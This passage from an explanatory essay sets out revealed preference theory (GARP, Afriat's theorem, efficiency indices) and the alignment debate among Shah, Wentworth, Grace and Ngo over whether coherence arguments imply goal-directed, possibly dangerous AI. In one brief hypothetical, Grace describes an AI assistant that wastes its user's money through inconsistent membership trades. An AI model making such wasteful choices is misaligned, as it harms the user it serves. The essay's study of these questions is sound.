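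With more goods, the same condition has to hold for every three of them. Pareto tried to show that consumers always meet such conditions. According to *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem*, Eugen Slutsky proved in 1915 that purchases must meet these conditions if they maximize a utility function.

Hosoya also shows that the condition is demanding. With three or more goods, the pricing rules that satisfy it are "nowhere dense" among all the rules that don't change too abruptly, which means roughly that close to any rule that satisfies it there are plenty that don't. Hosoya adds that a strong assumption can still be worth making. The result covers possible rules and doesn't show which ones real systems follow. A shopkeeper who kept losing coins might learn to price oil differently, but a bacterium whose surroundings never offered it a losing sequence of trades would lose nothing by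 keeping prices that fit no utility function. The price claim therefore doesn't establish the utility claim, because a system can have a definite price for everything at every moment and still have no utility function behind its prices.

Even when a utility function exists, the system may not be maximizing it. Suppose a family values each good in proportion to how much of it the family already has, so that U = (x² + y²)/2. Both goods cost 1 and the family has 2 to spend. The rate at which it would trade one good for the other matches the market rate only at one unit of each, where its utility is 1. Two units of either good would give it a utility of 2. A family that stops trading when the rates match therefore stops at the worst point on its budget line. Robert would make the same mistake if he split his money evenly between two programs with increasing returns. Hosoya needs a second condition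 to rule out such cases. If both conditions hold, a consumer that knows only its present rates, and keeps moving in directions that look better at those rates, can find the best affordable bundle. If the condition on lamps and oil fails, the consumer may keep returning to bundles it has already left.

### Testing a finite record

No observer has a system's prices at every point. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) describes two ways of calculating a utility function from purchases, but both start from a complete rule for what the consumer would buy, and real records contain only a limited number of purchases. In *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice*, Aguiar and Serrano (2018) point out that the condition ruling out losing circuits like the lamp trader's can't be tested on a finite record. GARP can be tested on such a record because it requires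 only the purchases themselves.

Suppose that on occasion t the prices are pₜ and the consumer buys the bundle xₜ. We write pₜ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. The bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to another bundle xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more at the time:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ.

If xₛ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict. A consumer who always wants more of something could have bought xₛ and used the leftover money to improve on it, so they must rank xₜ higher.

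Preferences can also be revealed indirectly, through a chain. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C, even if the consumer never chose A when C was affordable. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, then B is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to A. The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) applies the same rule to pairs of bundles but does not cover longer chains.

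This example of a violation is adapted from *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024). In the first week, bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a family buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. In the second week, bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and the family buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. It spends 10 each week, but the other week's basket would have cost only 8. So each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and the family violates both WARP and GARP.

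Suppose instead that at the same prices the family had bought (6,2) in the first week and (2,6) in the second. It would again have spent 10 each week, but the other basket would have cost 14 each time. Neither basket is revealed preferred to the other, so these purchases pass.

With two goods, WARP and GARP are equivalent, so an observer only has to check pairs of purchases. With three goods, purchases can pass every pairwise check and still violate GARP. This example is adapted from Aguiar and Serrano's paper, with the prices changed to avoid ties. On Monday a student buys an apple for 2 when a pear costs 1 and a plum costs 3. On Tuesday the student buys a pear for 2 when a plum costs 1 and an apple costs 3. On Wednesday the student buys a plum for 2 when an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 3. No two days conflict, but over all three the apple is revealed preferred to the pear, the pear to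 the plum, and the plum to the apple.

Integrability and WARP both have problems once there are three goods, and the problems are related. According to Aguiar and Serrano, Leonid Hurwicz and Marcel Richter showed in 1979 that when an observer knows everything a consumer would buy, GARP is equivalent to WARP plus a condition that rules out circuits like the lamp trader's.

### Afriat's theorem

GARP is necessary for maximizing a utility function, because utility around a forbidden cycle would have to fall at least once, never rise, and still return to its starting value. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is also sufficient. For any finite record of purchases at fixed prices per unit, the following three statements are equivalent.

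1. Some utility function fits the record, and it is one for which there is always something slightly better close to any bundle.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money on that occasion. Robert's λ likewise measured the lives he could save with an extra unit of money. The inequality means that the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most λₜ times the extra cost of xₛ at occasion t's prices.

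*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the inequalities follow if the utility function U is smooth and has diminishing returns. At the best affordable bundle, xₜ, the slopes of U equal the prices multiplied by λₜ. Because U has diminishing returns, it never rises above its tangent plane at xₜ, and the right side of the inequality is the height of that plane at xₛ.

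Deriving the numbers from GARP is harder. Dziewulski and colleagues first sort the bundles into levels. The top level contains the bundles to which nothing is strictly revealed preferred, and each lower level contains bundles to which some bundle above is strictly revealed preferred. They then assign utilities from the top down. They choose each new utility low enough to satisfy the limits set by the bundles above, and each new λ large enough that the bundles above satisfy the limits it sets. GARP ensures that bundles on the same level don't conflict.

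Once the numbers exist, the utility function is easy to write down:

U(x) = the smallest of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all occasions t.

If a bundle y was affordable on occasion t, then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most uₜ. The inequalities also imply that U(xₜ) is exactly uₜ, so no bundle the consumer could have afforded has a higher utility than the one they bought.

No such numbers exist for the family that bought (2,4) and (4,2). Its two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

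For the family that bought (6,2) and (2,6), the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂. If both λs are 1, these hold when the two utilities are equal and when either is 3 higher than the other. So the family could like the two baskets equally or prefer either one. Passing the test shows that some utility function fits the purchases, but it doesn't show which one, or even how that function ranks the two baskets.

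An observer can still learn from the whole set of utility functions that fit. Krishnamurthy applies Afriat's theorem to a radar that adjusts its signals as it tracks a drone. The drone's movements serve as prices, and the radar's responses serve as purchases. If the responses pass the test, the observer can calculate the range of utility functions that fit them and use it to predict how the radar will respond next. The method needs a known constraint on each response, corresponding to the shopper's budget.

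Some properties of a utility function can't be tested with any finite record of this kind. The function in Afriat's construction is always concave, which means that the utility of a mix of two bundles is at least the average of their utilities. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that assuming concavity therefore adds no predictions to those that follow from assuming that a slightly better bundle is always close by. For example, a family that maximizes x² + y² spends all its money on the cheaper good, and so does a family that maximizes x + y. Only the second function is concave, but purchases at fixed prices can't distinguish them. Dziewulski and colleagues report that concavity becomes testable if the price per unit can vary with the amount bought, or if the record is infinite.

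### Where GARP is too strict or too lenient

Afriat's theorem assumes that the consumer can buy any fraction of a unit. Without that assumption, a utility maximizer can violate GARP, as an example from Dziewulski and colleagues shows. A shopper with 3 coins buys a cup when cups cost 3 and bowls cost 2, and then buys a bowl when bowls cost 3 and cups cost 2. This violates GARP because the shopper bought each item when the other was cheaper. But if the shopper wants as many items as possible and can only buy whole ones, both choices were optimal, since 3 coins could never buy more than one item. Buying the cheaper item would only have left a coin the shopper couldn't use. If that coin could have bought a little of anything else the shopper wanted, the violation would again be a sign of waste.

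GARP can also be too lenient, especially about gambles. Suppose a ticket paying £100 if a fair coin lands heads costs £20, and a ticket paying £100 if it lands tails costs £10. Someone spends £20 on a heads ticket, when the same money would have bought two tails tickets and an equal chance of winning £200. Almost anyone would call this a mistake, but a single purchase can't violate GARP, which treats the two tickets as different goods, like bread and cheese, and allows any preference between them. To catch the mistake, Dziewulski and colleagues use a stricter version of GARP, in which a purchase reveals a preference for what was bought over anything plainly worse than something the buyer could have afforded. One heads ticket is plainly worse than two tails tickets, so the purchase implies that the buyer prefers the heads ticket to itself, which is a contradiction.

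So a record that passes GARP supports the utility claim only in its ordinal form.

### Measuring a violation

One careless purchase in a hundred is enough to violate GARP, so researchers usually ask how far a record is from passing. Their standard measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

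pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ.

Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those in which the alternative was only slightly cheaper. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the record satisfies GARP. For the family that bought (2,4) and (4,2), the CCEI is 0.8, because the other basket stays strictly cheaper until each week's budget of 10 is cut to 8.

Many researchers would say that this family wasted 20 percent of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that they rarely explain what the family could have obtained for 20 percent less. It can't be the same utility, because no utility function fits the family's choices, and it can't always be the same goods. In one of Echenique's examples, a consumer buys one bundle on each of two occasions, spending 1 each time. The second bundle would have cost 0.5 on the first occasion, and the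 first bundle would have cost 0.8 on the second. The CCEI is 0.8, because removing one comparison is enough to break the cycle. But the consumer could have bought the same two bundles for 1.3 instead of 2 by swapping the occasions, a saving of 35 percent.

Echenique also compares two shoppers who each have two sets of tastes. One follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, and the other switches every period. The first shopper seems much more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict, not on how often conflicts occur.

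Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by stating more carefully what it measures. If a consumer has a CCEI of 0.9, there is a utility function according to which the consumer never spent more than about 10 percent too much for the utility obtained. For every well-behaved utility function, there is also at least one purchase where the consumer could have had the same utility for about 10 percent less. Echenique accepts this formulation, which is more modest than the usual claim about wasted income because it concerns the worst purchase and not the total. Researchers still use the index widely. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) calls it the standard measure and interprets one minus the CCEI as a limit on waste. A subject wastes "up to" that fraction of each budget, so a score of 0.8 means up to 20 percent.

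The money-pump index, which Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, is based on how much a trader could gain from cycles in a buyer's choices. In the first week, a trader could sell the family its basket of (2,4) for 10 and buy (4,2) for 8. In the second, the trader could sell the family (4,2) for 10 and buy (2,4) for 8. The trader would end with no goods and a profit of 4 out of the 20 the family spent. Lanier and colleagues explain that the trader isn't essential, because the family could have saved the same 4 by buying each basket in the other week.

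For this family, the loss is 20 percent, which matches its CCEI. For Echenique's consumer, the loss is 35 percent, more than the CCEI implies, because the money-pump calculation adds the losses at every step of the cycle, while the CCEI depends only on the smallest loss.

However, a consumer can be open to a money pump in this sense without violating GARP. Lanier and colleagues imagine a consumer who buys (1,1) when both goods cost 1 and (2,2) when both cost 2. A trader who sold the consumer each bundle and bought the other one at the same prices would lose 2 the first time and gain 4 the second, for a profit of 2. But the purchases satisfy GARP, and the consumer may just be buying more for a festival when prices happen to be high. To be safe from every pump of this kind, a consumer needs more than a utility function. Afriat's inequalities must hold with the same λ on every occasion, so that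 an extra coin is always worth the same amount of utility. Lanier and colleagues therefore also define a constrained pump, in which the trader may not lose money at any step. A constrained pump exists exactly when the purchases violate GARP.

Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks suggested another measure, the number of purchases an observer must discard before the rest pass. Over ten periods, that number is one for the steadier of Echenique's two shoppers and five for the other. But the count ignores how large each mistake was. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that money-pump indices can jump when a choice changes only slightly, whereas the CCEI changes smoothly. However, the CCEI can equal 1 even when a record violates GARP. This happens if one comparison in a cycle is an exact tie, because the smallest reduction in the budget removes that comparison. Andrews proves that drawing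 the prices at random makes such ties vanishingly unlikely, as long as the consumer always spends the whole budget.

### Tests that are hard to fail

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would have earned it. Suppose that prices never change, a family's income rises every year, and the family always spends all of it. The family can never violate GARP, whatever it buys, because it could not have afforded any year's basket in an earlier year.

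Even when budget lines cross, the test may catch few errors. Suppose the shopper in the bread and cheese example spends a random share of each budget of 10 on bread. The shopper violates GARP only if each week's basket would have cost less than 10 in the other week. Each basket has a one-third probability of meeting this condition, so both meet it with a probability of one ninth, and the shopper passes eight times out of nine.

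If the family's second budget is 19 instead of 10, the lines still cross, but close to one end. Almost any basket from the first week would be affordable in the second, but hardly any basket from the second week would have been affordable in the first. The random shopper fails only about once in sixty attempts.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed using such random shoppers to measure a test's power, meaning its ability to detect behaviour that doesn't maximize utility. (Gary Becker had earlier used random consumers to make a point about how much budgets alone can explain.) The researcher simulates many random choices from the budgets the real subjects faced and counts how many violate GARP. The real subjects' consistency needs some explanation if they pass far more often than the random shoppers, but not if both groups nearly always pass.

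Adding budgets usually makes the test harder for a random shopper to pass. If the shopper faces each of the two original budgets five times instead of once, the probability of passing falls from 89 percent to about 25 percent. Tolerating small violations makes the test easier to pass. With one choice from each budget, and any CCEI of 0.8 or more counted as a pass, the random shopper passes 96 percent of the time. A researcher who reports how many subjects scored above some threshold should therefore also report how many random shoppers did.

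Random choice is only one alternative to maximizing utility, and it is used for convenience rather than realism. A test may catch a shopper who picks at random and still miss one whose tastes drift slowly or who makes mistakes only when prices are unusual. The test's power also depends on which bundles people choose. If two budget lines cross at a point where a family would have to live almost entirely on cheese, a family that likes variety will never choose anything close to the region where its choices could contradict each other.

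Aguiar and Serrano report that pass rates for GARP are usually very low in experiments and supermarket records, where prices vary a great deal. They find high pass rates only in exceptional cases, such as household surveys, and attribute these to prices that vary too little for the test to have much power. Andrews raises a similar concern about tests of language models that use only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and points out that researchers could easily make these tests harder, since collecting thousands of choices from a model is much cheaper than collecting them from a person.

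## Whether every behaviour maximizes some utility function

An observer who can define the options after seeing the behaviour can make any record pass a consistency test. The family that bought (2,4) one week and (4,2) the next violated GARP, but the observer could claim that the family cares about the fortnight as a whole and wanted exactly this sequence of baskets. If that sequence has a utility of 1 and every other sequence has a utility of 0, the family maximized its utility.

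A rock lying in a field also maximizes a utility function, one that gives 1 to lying in that field and 0 to everything else. It also maximizes the function that gives every outcome the same number, because no outcome is then better than any other. The triviality objection is that if every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximizes one.

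Afriat's theorem avoids the objection by assuming in advance of any purchase data that utility depends only on the goods in the basket, and that every bundle has a slightly better one close to it. The first assumption rules out the function about fortnights, and the second rules out the function that gives every bundle the same number. Both assumptions are fairly safe for shoppers, but it is much less obvious what to assume about a bacterium or a machine.

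### Shah's function over histories

The best-known version of the objection is Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah was answering an argument that builds on Yudkowsky's suggestion about undetectable incoherence. According to that argument, if people could not catch a very intelligent system wasting anything, they should model it as maximizing expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Many people think expected utility maximizers are dangerous, so the argument seems to show that any very intelligent system is dangerous.

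Shah imagines an observer who knows a system's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history, including histories that never happen. Let h be a history and a an action. The observer can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system then receives a utility of 1 at every step. Any other policy would yield less, so the system maximizes U whatever its policy is.

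The function needs a small change if the system can end its own existence. Suppose a robot's policy takes it off the edge of a roof on its third step, for a total of 3 points. If the robot stepped back instead, it would lose one point and then earn many more. The observer can fix this by giving 0 to every step after the robot departs from the policy.

Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions, one for each history. All three maximize expected utility, and nobody can exploit any of them. But none of them seems to be pursuing a goal in the everyday sense that Shah has in mind. They might even be intelligent, since the robot, for example, could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on how it twitches.

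Shah concludes that knowing a system is intelligent, or that some utility function fits its behaviour, is not enough to infer that it has goals. He calls the requirement to look like an expected utility maximizer "a vacuous constraint". He does not conclude that future AI systems will lack goals. He agrees that nobody would build a robot with an excellent model of the world and then let it twitch, but that is a fact about the people who build robots, and no coherence theorem implies it. He also expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually behave as if it had a goal, because a function someone can write down must be fairly simple.

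Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) restates the argument that maximizing some utility function does not imply having a goal, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Fernandez considers the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

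Shah's argument has to be reconciled with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms. An agent can violate those axioms, but Shah points out that most of them concern probabilities. In a world without chance, they require only that preferences be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An observer who sees one history unfold can always satisfy this requirement by ranking that history above the ones that didn't happen.

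A utility function is normally useful because it is short. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the choices between them are transitive, one ranking of the outcomes describes every choice. Lotteries over those outcomes form infinitely many pairs, and 10 numbers are still enough. Shah's function is as long as the policy it describes. An observer can write it down only after learning the policy, so it can't predict a choice the observer doesn't already know. The rule that light takes the quickest path was more useful, since it explained both how mirrors reflect light and how water bends it.

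One possible remedy is to define utility over states of the world at a single moment instead of over whole histories. Shah accepts that this would make the theorem more interesting, but he thinks it leaves out things people care about. For example, a collector may care whether a painting was a gift or stolen, even though it looks the same on the wall either way. Shah also sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI system would have this kind of utility function.

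### Money as a measuring stick

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, agrees that every system fits some utility function, but he denies that this makes coherence theorems empty. He says the theorems are about utility over particular outcomes, measured by a particular resource. More of the resource must be better, other things being equal, and amounts of it must add up, as lengths do. Money usually has both properties.

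Suppose a diner has an anchovy pizza and m dollars. The diner pays $1 to change it for pepperoni, $1 to change that for mushroom, and $1 to change that for anchovy. If the diner has a utility function U that depends only on the topping and the money, and never makes a trade that lowers it, then

U(anchovy, m) ≤ U(pepperoni, m − 1) ≤ U(mushroom, m − 2) ≤ U(anchovy, m − 3).

But if more money is always better, U(anchovy, m − 3) must be less than U(anchovy, m), which is a contradiction. So a diner who loses $3 in this way cannot be maximizing a utility function over toppings and money in which more money is always better.

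The diner's payments do not rule out every utility function. The diner may not want more money, or may enjoy trying different toppings, in which case the utility function covers the whole evening and not just the last pizza. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris, so the airline has not tricked them. But if the diner pays for the same three changes before the kitchen has started cooking, a taste for variety can't explain the payments.

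The second property of money matters for measuring how much the diner prefers one topping to another. Suppose the diner would pay at most $1 to move from pepperoni to mushroom and at most $2 to move from mushroom to anchovy. Then moving straight from pepperoni to anchovy should be worth $3. If the diner values it at only $2, a waiter could charge $3 for the two smaller steps, refund $2 for the return to pepperoni, and keep $1 each time around. This assumes that a dollar is worth about the same to the diner throughout, but the diner, like Robert, may want dollars only for what they can buy.

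### A theorem about final states

Wentworth later gave a version of his reply that uses neither money nor trades. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which he wrote with David Lorell, concerns a deterministic Markov decision process. In this model, a system observes its current state and takes one action at each step, and that state and action fully determine the next state. The number of steps is fixed, and only the final state has any value.

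Imagine a robot in a house with a cellar, a kitchen above it and an attic at the top. At each step, it can stay or move one floor up or down. Ending in the attic is worth 3, in the kitchen 1, and in the cellar 0.

The way to find the best policy is to work backwards from the end, a method called backward induction. Let V(S, t) be the best final value the robot can still reach from state S at time t. Then

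V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the robot can reach from S in one step.

With one step left, the attic and the kitchen both have a V of 3, because the robot can end in the attic from either. The cellar has a V of 1, because the robot can get no further than the kitchen. With two steps left, all three floors have a V of 3, but a robot in the cellar must climb immediately, even though the kitchen is worth only 1. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest V within reach.

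Suppose the robot always stays put. It stays in the cellar when it could go to the kitchen, which is optimal only if the cellar is worth at least as much as the kitchen. It also stays in the kitchen when it could go to the cellar, so both choices are optimal only if the two rooms are worth the same. The same argument applies to the kitchen and the attic. Staying put is therefore optimal only if every final state is worth the same, in which case every policy is optimal.

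The proof for other policies extends this reasoning. Suppose that from one state a policy moves to A when it could have moved to B, and that from another state at the same time it moves to B when it could have moved to A. If both moves are optimal, A and B must have the same V, so the final states the policy reaches from A and B must have equal value. If such equalities link all the final states together, the policy is optimal only when all those states have equal value. If they link only some of them, the observer can sort the final states into groups and rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others, to find unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

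A real rock passes this test because it can't move. If each state leads only to itself, staying put is optimal whatever the final states are worth. Under the theorem, staying put is evidence against a preference among final states only when the system could have gone elsewhere.

The result depends on giving no rewards along the way. Suppose an observer adds a bonus of 4 for every step the robot stays put. This changes the totals when two steps are left.

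| Starting floor | Staying put | Best other plan | Staying put, with bonuses | Best other plan, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 3 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Cellar | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The bonuses make staying put the best plan everywhere, including in the kitchen and the cellar, where it would otherwise be a mistake. The final values haven't changed. The same method works for any policy, as long as the observer rewards whatever the policy does at each step by more than it could gain later from doing something else. This is very close to Shah's construction, and it explains why Wentworth and Lorell insist that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff".

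They compare their theorem to the physics of electric fields. A physicist who can put charges anywhere can produce any field, so the shape of a field alone never proves that it isn't electric. Far fewer fields are possible in regions without charges. Similarly, the theorem restricts what a system does at moments its goal does not directly concern, when the system acts only for the sake of something later.

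Two other features of the theorem address common complaints about coherence arguments. It does not assume a trader who exploits people, so it applies to a system that never meets one. It also works for systems that are only nearly optimal. If the robot never loses more than a small amount ε by staying put, the final values differ by at most ε.

One reader objected that the theorem begs the question. Coherence theorems normally start with preferences and derive a utility function from them, whereas this one starts with values over final states and describes the policies that serve them. Wentworth replied that this was intentional. He starts with the idea of a system steering some distant part of the world and asks what its behaviour would have to look like. The reader accepted that he had misunderstood the theorem's purpose, but his objection still limits how it can be used. An observer can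 use the theorem to reject the hypothesis that a policy serves some preference among final states, but it is no evidence that any particular system has such a preference.

The theorem also rules nothing out unless different routes can lead to the same state. Suppose a visitor chooses prize A after coming in by the front door and prize B after coming in by the side door. If the final state records only the prize, the visitor has been inconsistent. If it also records the door, the visitor has faced two different choices, and some set of unequal values makes both optimal. If every state contained a complete record of its past, no choice would come up twice and every policy would count as consistent. Physical events leave traces, so perhaps no two routes lead to exactly the same state of the universe. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system must therefore leave most of those traces out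 of the description, and the result depends on which traces they leave out.

Wentworth and Lorell consider the absence of uncertainty the theorem's most important limitation. They could easily extend it to actions with random effects, but the proof fails if the system doesn't know which state it is in, because assigning a value to each earlier state no longer makes sense. A fuller theorem would have to derive the system's beliefs, as well as its values, from its behaviour. Bacteria, hospitals and markets all have incomplete information about their state, so the theorem illustrates how coherence can have content but doesn't yet provide a test for such systems.

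### Where Shah and Wentworth agree

When Wentworth complained that it was "wildly misleading" to describe all behaviour as expected utility maximization, Shah largely agreed. He said the phrase was misleading in isolation, but he had found no other way to make his point about arguments that assume only intelligence or coherence. Wentworth and Lorell attribute the triviality objection to ignorance of what coherence says, but they make an exception for Shah.

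Both accept that coherence has content once an observer makes further assumptions. Shah's example is the assumption that the system values some resource only as a means to other things. He also agrees that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if the observer knows what the system would have done in other circumstances. This second concession is surprising because his own utility function already covers every possible history. Counterfactual behaviour can refute a utility function only if the observer has also limited what that function can depend on. In the house example, the observer had to know what the robot would do from every floor and also assume that only the last floor mattered.

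Shah thinks the right assumptions will often be easy to find for a particular system. He objects to applying coherence theorems to a system when all we know about it is that it is intelligent, but not to Wentworth's expectation that the theorems will yield substantial predictions even about bacteria searching for food.

### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still be informative. A loaded die can land on any of its six faces, but someone who knows it is loaded will bet differently. Coherence might similarly make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible.

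Her argument depends on the difference between looking coherent and being coherent. Suppose an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Suppose also that the assistant prefers better memberships and prefers saving money, but weighs the two differently each time. An observer could still fit some strange utility function to its choices by saying that it wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes agreeing to things. Even so, if the assistant can notice the waste and correct it, it has a reason to change.

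Grace also imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

She suggests that incoherence might disappear in three ways. The system might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent competitors might do better. Training can be one way for makers to reform a system. If a designer scores a robot only on where it ends up, going round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove that behaviour. The robot is then unlikely to acquire an unlimited preference for going in circles, even though that preference would be coherent.

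Grace expects reform of this kind to produce a less conflicted version of the original system. If a creature's price for a red ball wavers between 10 and 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on something like 12. It is much less likely to start wanting the exact sequence of purchases it has already made. A less conflicted system will usually pursue its aims more effectively because it wastes less effort. But a creature that consistently trades 15 blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is already coherent, so it would have no internal pressure to change.

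She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and it has not made human beings coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should want to change by its own standards, since the diner who lost $3 thought each dollar well spent. And the pressure might not affect a system with nothing like preferences inside it at all.

In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that she had not explained what these inner preferences are. In a footnote, she tries to define them as a tendency to produce certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, but that is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of computer game characters. Health points resemble something real, because people do die if they suffer enough damage, and one could prove theorems about them. But a surgeon designing an artificial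 liver would learn little from being told to maximize its health points. Ngo thinks nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent, as opposed to a mathematical one, to maximize expected utility. If he is right, the pressure Grace describes may well exist, but nobody can say exactly what it pushes systems towards.

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken what he was arguing against. He thinks her argument works if a system already cares about fairly simple things, but he was denying that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything. They came to agree that coherence might lead a system from having goals weakly, sometimes being drawn towards certain outcomes, to pursuing them consistently. Neither claimed to know how strong this effect is, and both thought it probably vanishes for a system with no goals at all. Grace then wrote a summary, which Shah approved and AI Impacts published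 as *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* In it, she grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because a utility function could always rate that history above the rest.

### Recognizing a resource

Wentworth's measuring stick overcomes the triviality objection only if the observer already knows what the resource is. This is easy with people, because everyone knows that diners would rather keep their money. Wentworth asks what program he could run on a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics to find the resources in it.

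Defining a resource as whatever the agents in that world try to get more of and avoid wasting is circular if an agent is defined as whatever uses resources efficiently. The observer, who was hoping to use resources to find out which parts of the world are agents, would have to identify the agents first. An observer could even call the rock efficient by choosing a suitable resource, such as stillness.

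One way out is to start with things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy. A system that wastes energy will usually have less influence on the world, whatever it is trying to do. Wentworth considers this a sensible reason to use energy or money as a measuring stick, but he calls the argument intuitive, not mathematical. It also leaves hard cases, such as someone who understands the world very well and is about to start a company that will almost certainly succeed, but has no money or contacts yet. That person's understanding will soon earn them money they can use to get results, but it is hard to say whether the understanding is a resource, or how an observer could measure it.

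The toy theorem uses distance in time instead of naming a resource. An observer of an unfamiliar world might find it easier to identify what is far away in time than what is valuable, but would still have to decide which features of the distant state to count.

Wentworth has also sketched a way to derive resources from the structure of a system's decisions. Suppose a system acts in several settings that affect one another only slightly, and only through a few quantities. In Robert's hospital, for example, the dialysis unit may affect the maternity ward only through the amount of money it leaves in the budget. An observer could discover this by tracing causes and effects, without first assuming that Robert wants money. Wasting money in one department would then reduce what he could do in all the others. Wentworth presents this as his best guess at what a better coherence theorem would look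 like, and he has not proved that the quantities it picks out would behave like a measuring stick.

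## Why an efficient market has prices but no utility function

Traders in a market post their prices, so nobody has to infer them. Economists usually study an idealized competitive market, where everyone can buy or sell as much as they like at the going prices and nobody is big enough to change them. The market is in equilibrium when the amount of each good people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell. Each trader has then adjusted their holdings until their marginal rate of substitution matches the market's price ratio. Since everyone values the goods at the same rate, no further exchange could help one trader without hurting another, so the allocation is Pareto efficient.

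A competitive market avoids waste, but in general it has no utility function, at least none that depends only on what the market as a whole holds. Avoiding waste is therefore not enough to give a system such a utility function. Wentworth recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* that his interest in the subject began when he asked what the utility function of the world's financial markets is.

### Two traders and a hidden variable

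Suppose two traders, A and B, own 10 units of x and 10 units of y between them. A always spends three quarters of A's wealth on x, B always spends a quarter of B's wealth on x, and each spends the rest on y. Each maximizes an ordinary utility function, x^(3/4)·y^(1/4) for A and x^(1/4)·y^(3/4) for B.

Let the price of y be 1, let p be the price of x, and let w be A's share of the total wealth. The share of all wealth that goes on x is

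s = (3/4)w + (1/4)(1 − w) = 1/4 + w/2.

In equilibrium, this spending must equal the value of the total supply of x. So 10p = s(10p + 10), which gives p = s/(1 − s).

| A's share of wealth | A holds (x, y) | B holds (x, y) | Price of x in units of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (5, 1) | (5, 9) | 3/5 |
| 1/2 | (7.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 7.5) | 1 |
| 3/4 | (9, 5) | (1, 5) | 5/3 |

Every row shows an efficient allocation of the same totals. In the last row, for example, A and B would both give up 5/3 of a unit of y for one more unit of x, so they have no reason to trade. If a smooth utility function U(X, Y) over the total holdings described this market, the price would be the ratio of its slopes at (10, 10), which is a single number. But the market can have a price of 3/5, 1 or 5/3 at that point, depending on who owns what.

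The distribution of wealth is a hidden state of this market, meaning that it affects the market's behaviour but does not appear in the observer's description of what the market holds. The trader who likes x has become richer and neither trader's tastes have changed, but an observer who recorded only totals and prices might think the market had developed a stronger taste for x.

A change in how income is divided can make a market fail GARP even when all its members pass. Suppose A and B have a combined income of 10 each week. In the first week, x costs 1, y costs 2, and A receives a tenth of the income. Together they buy 3 units of x and 3.5 of y. In the second week, x costs 2, y costs 1, and A receives nine tenths. Together they buy 3.5 units of x and 3 of y. Each week's combined basket would have cost only 9.5 in the other week, so their combined purchases violate GARP. A researcher who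 treated A and B as one shopper would conclude that the shopper was irrational.

### When one imaginary trader can stand in for many

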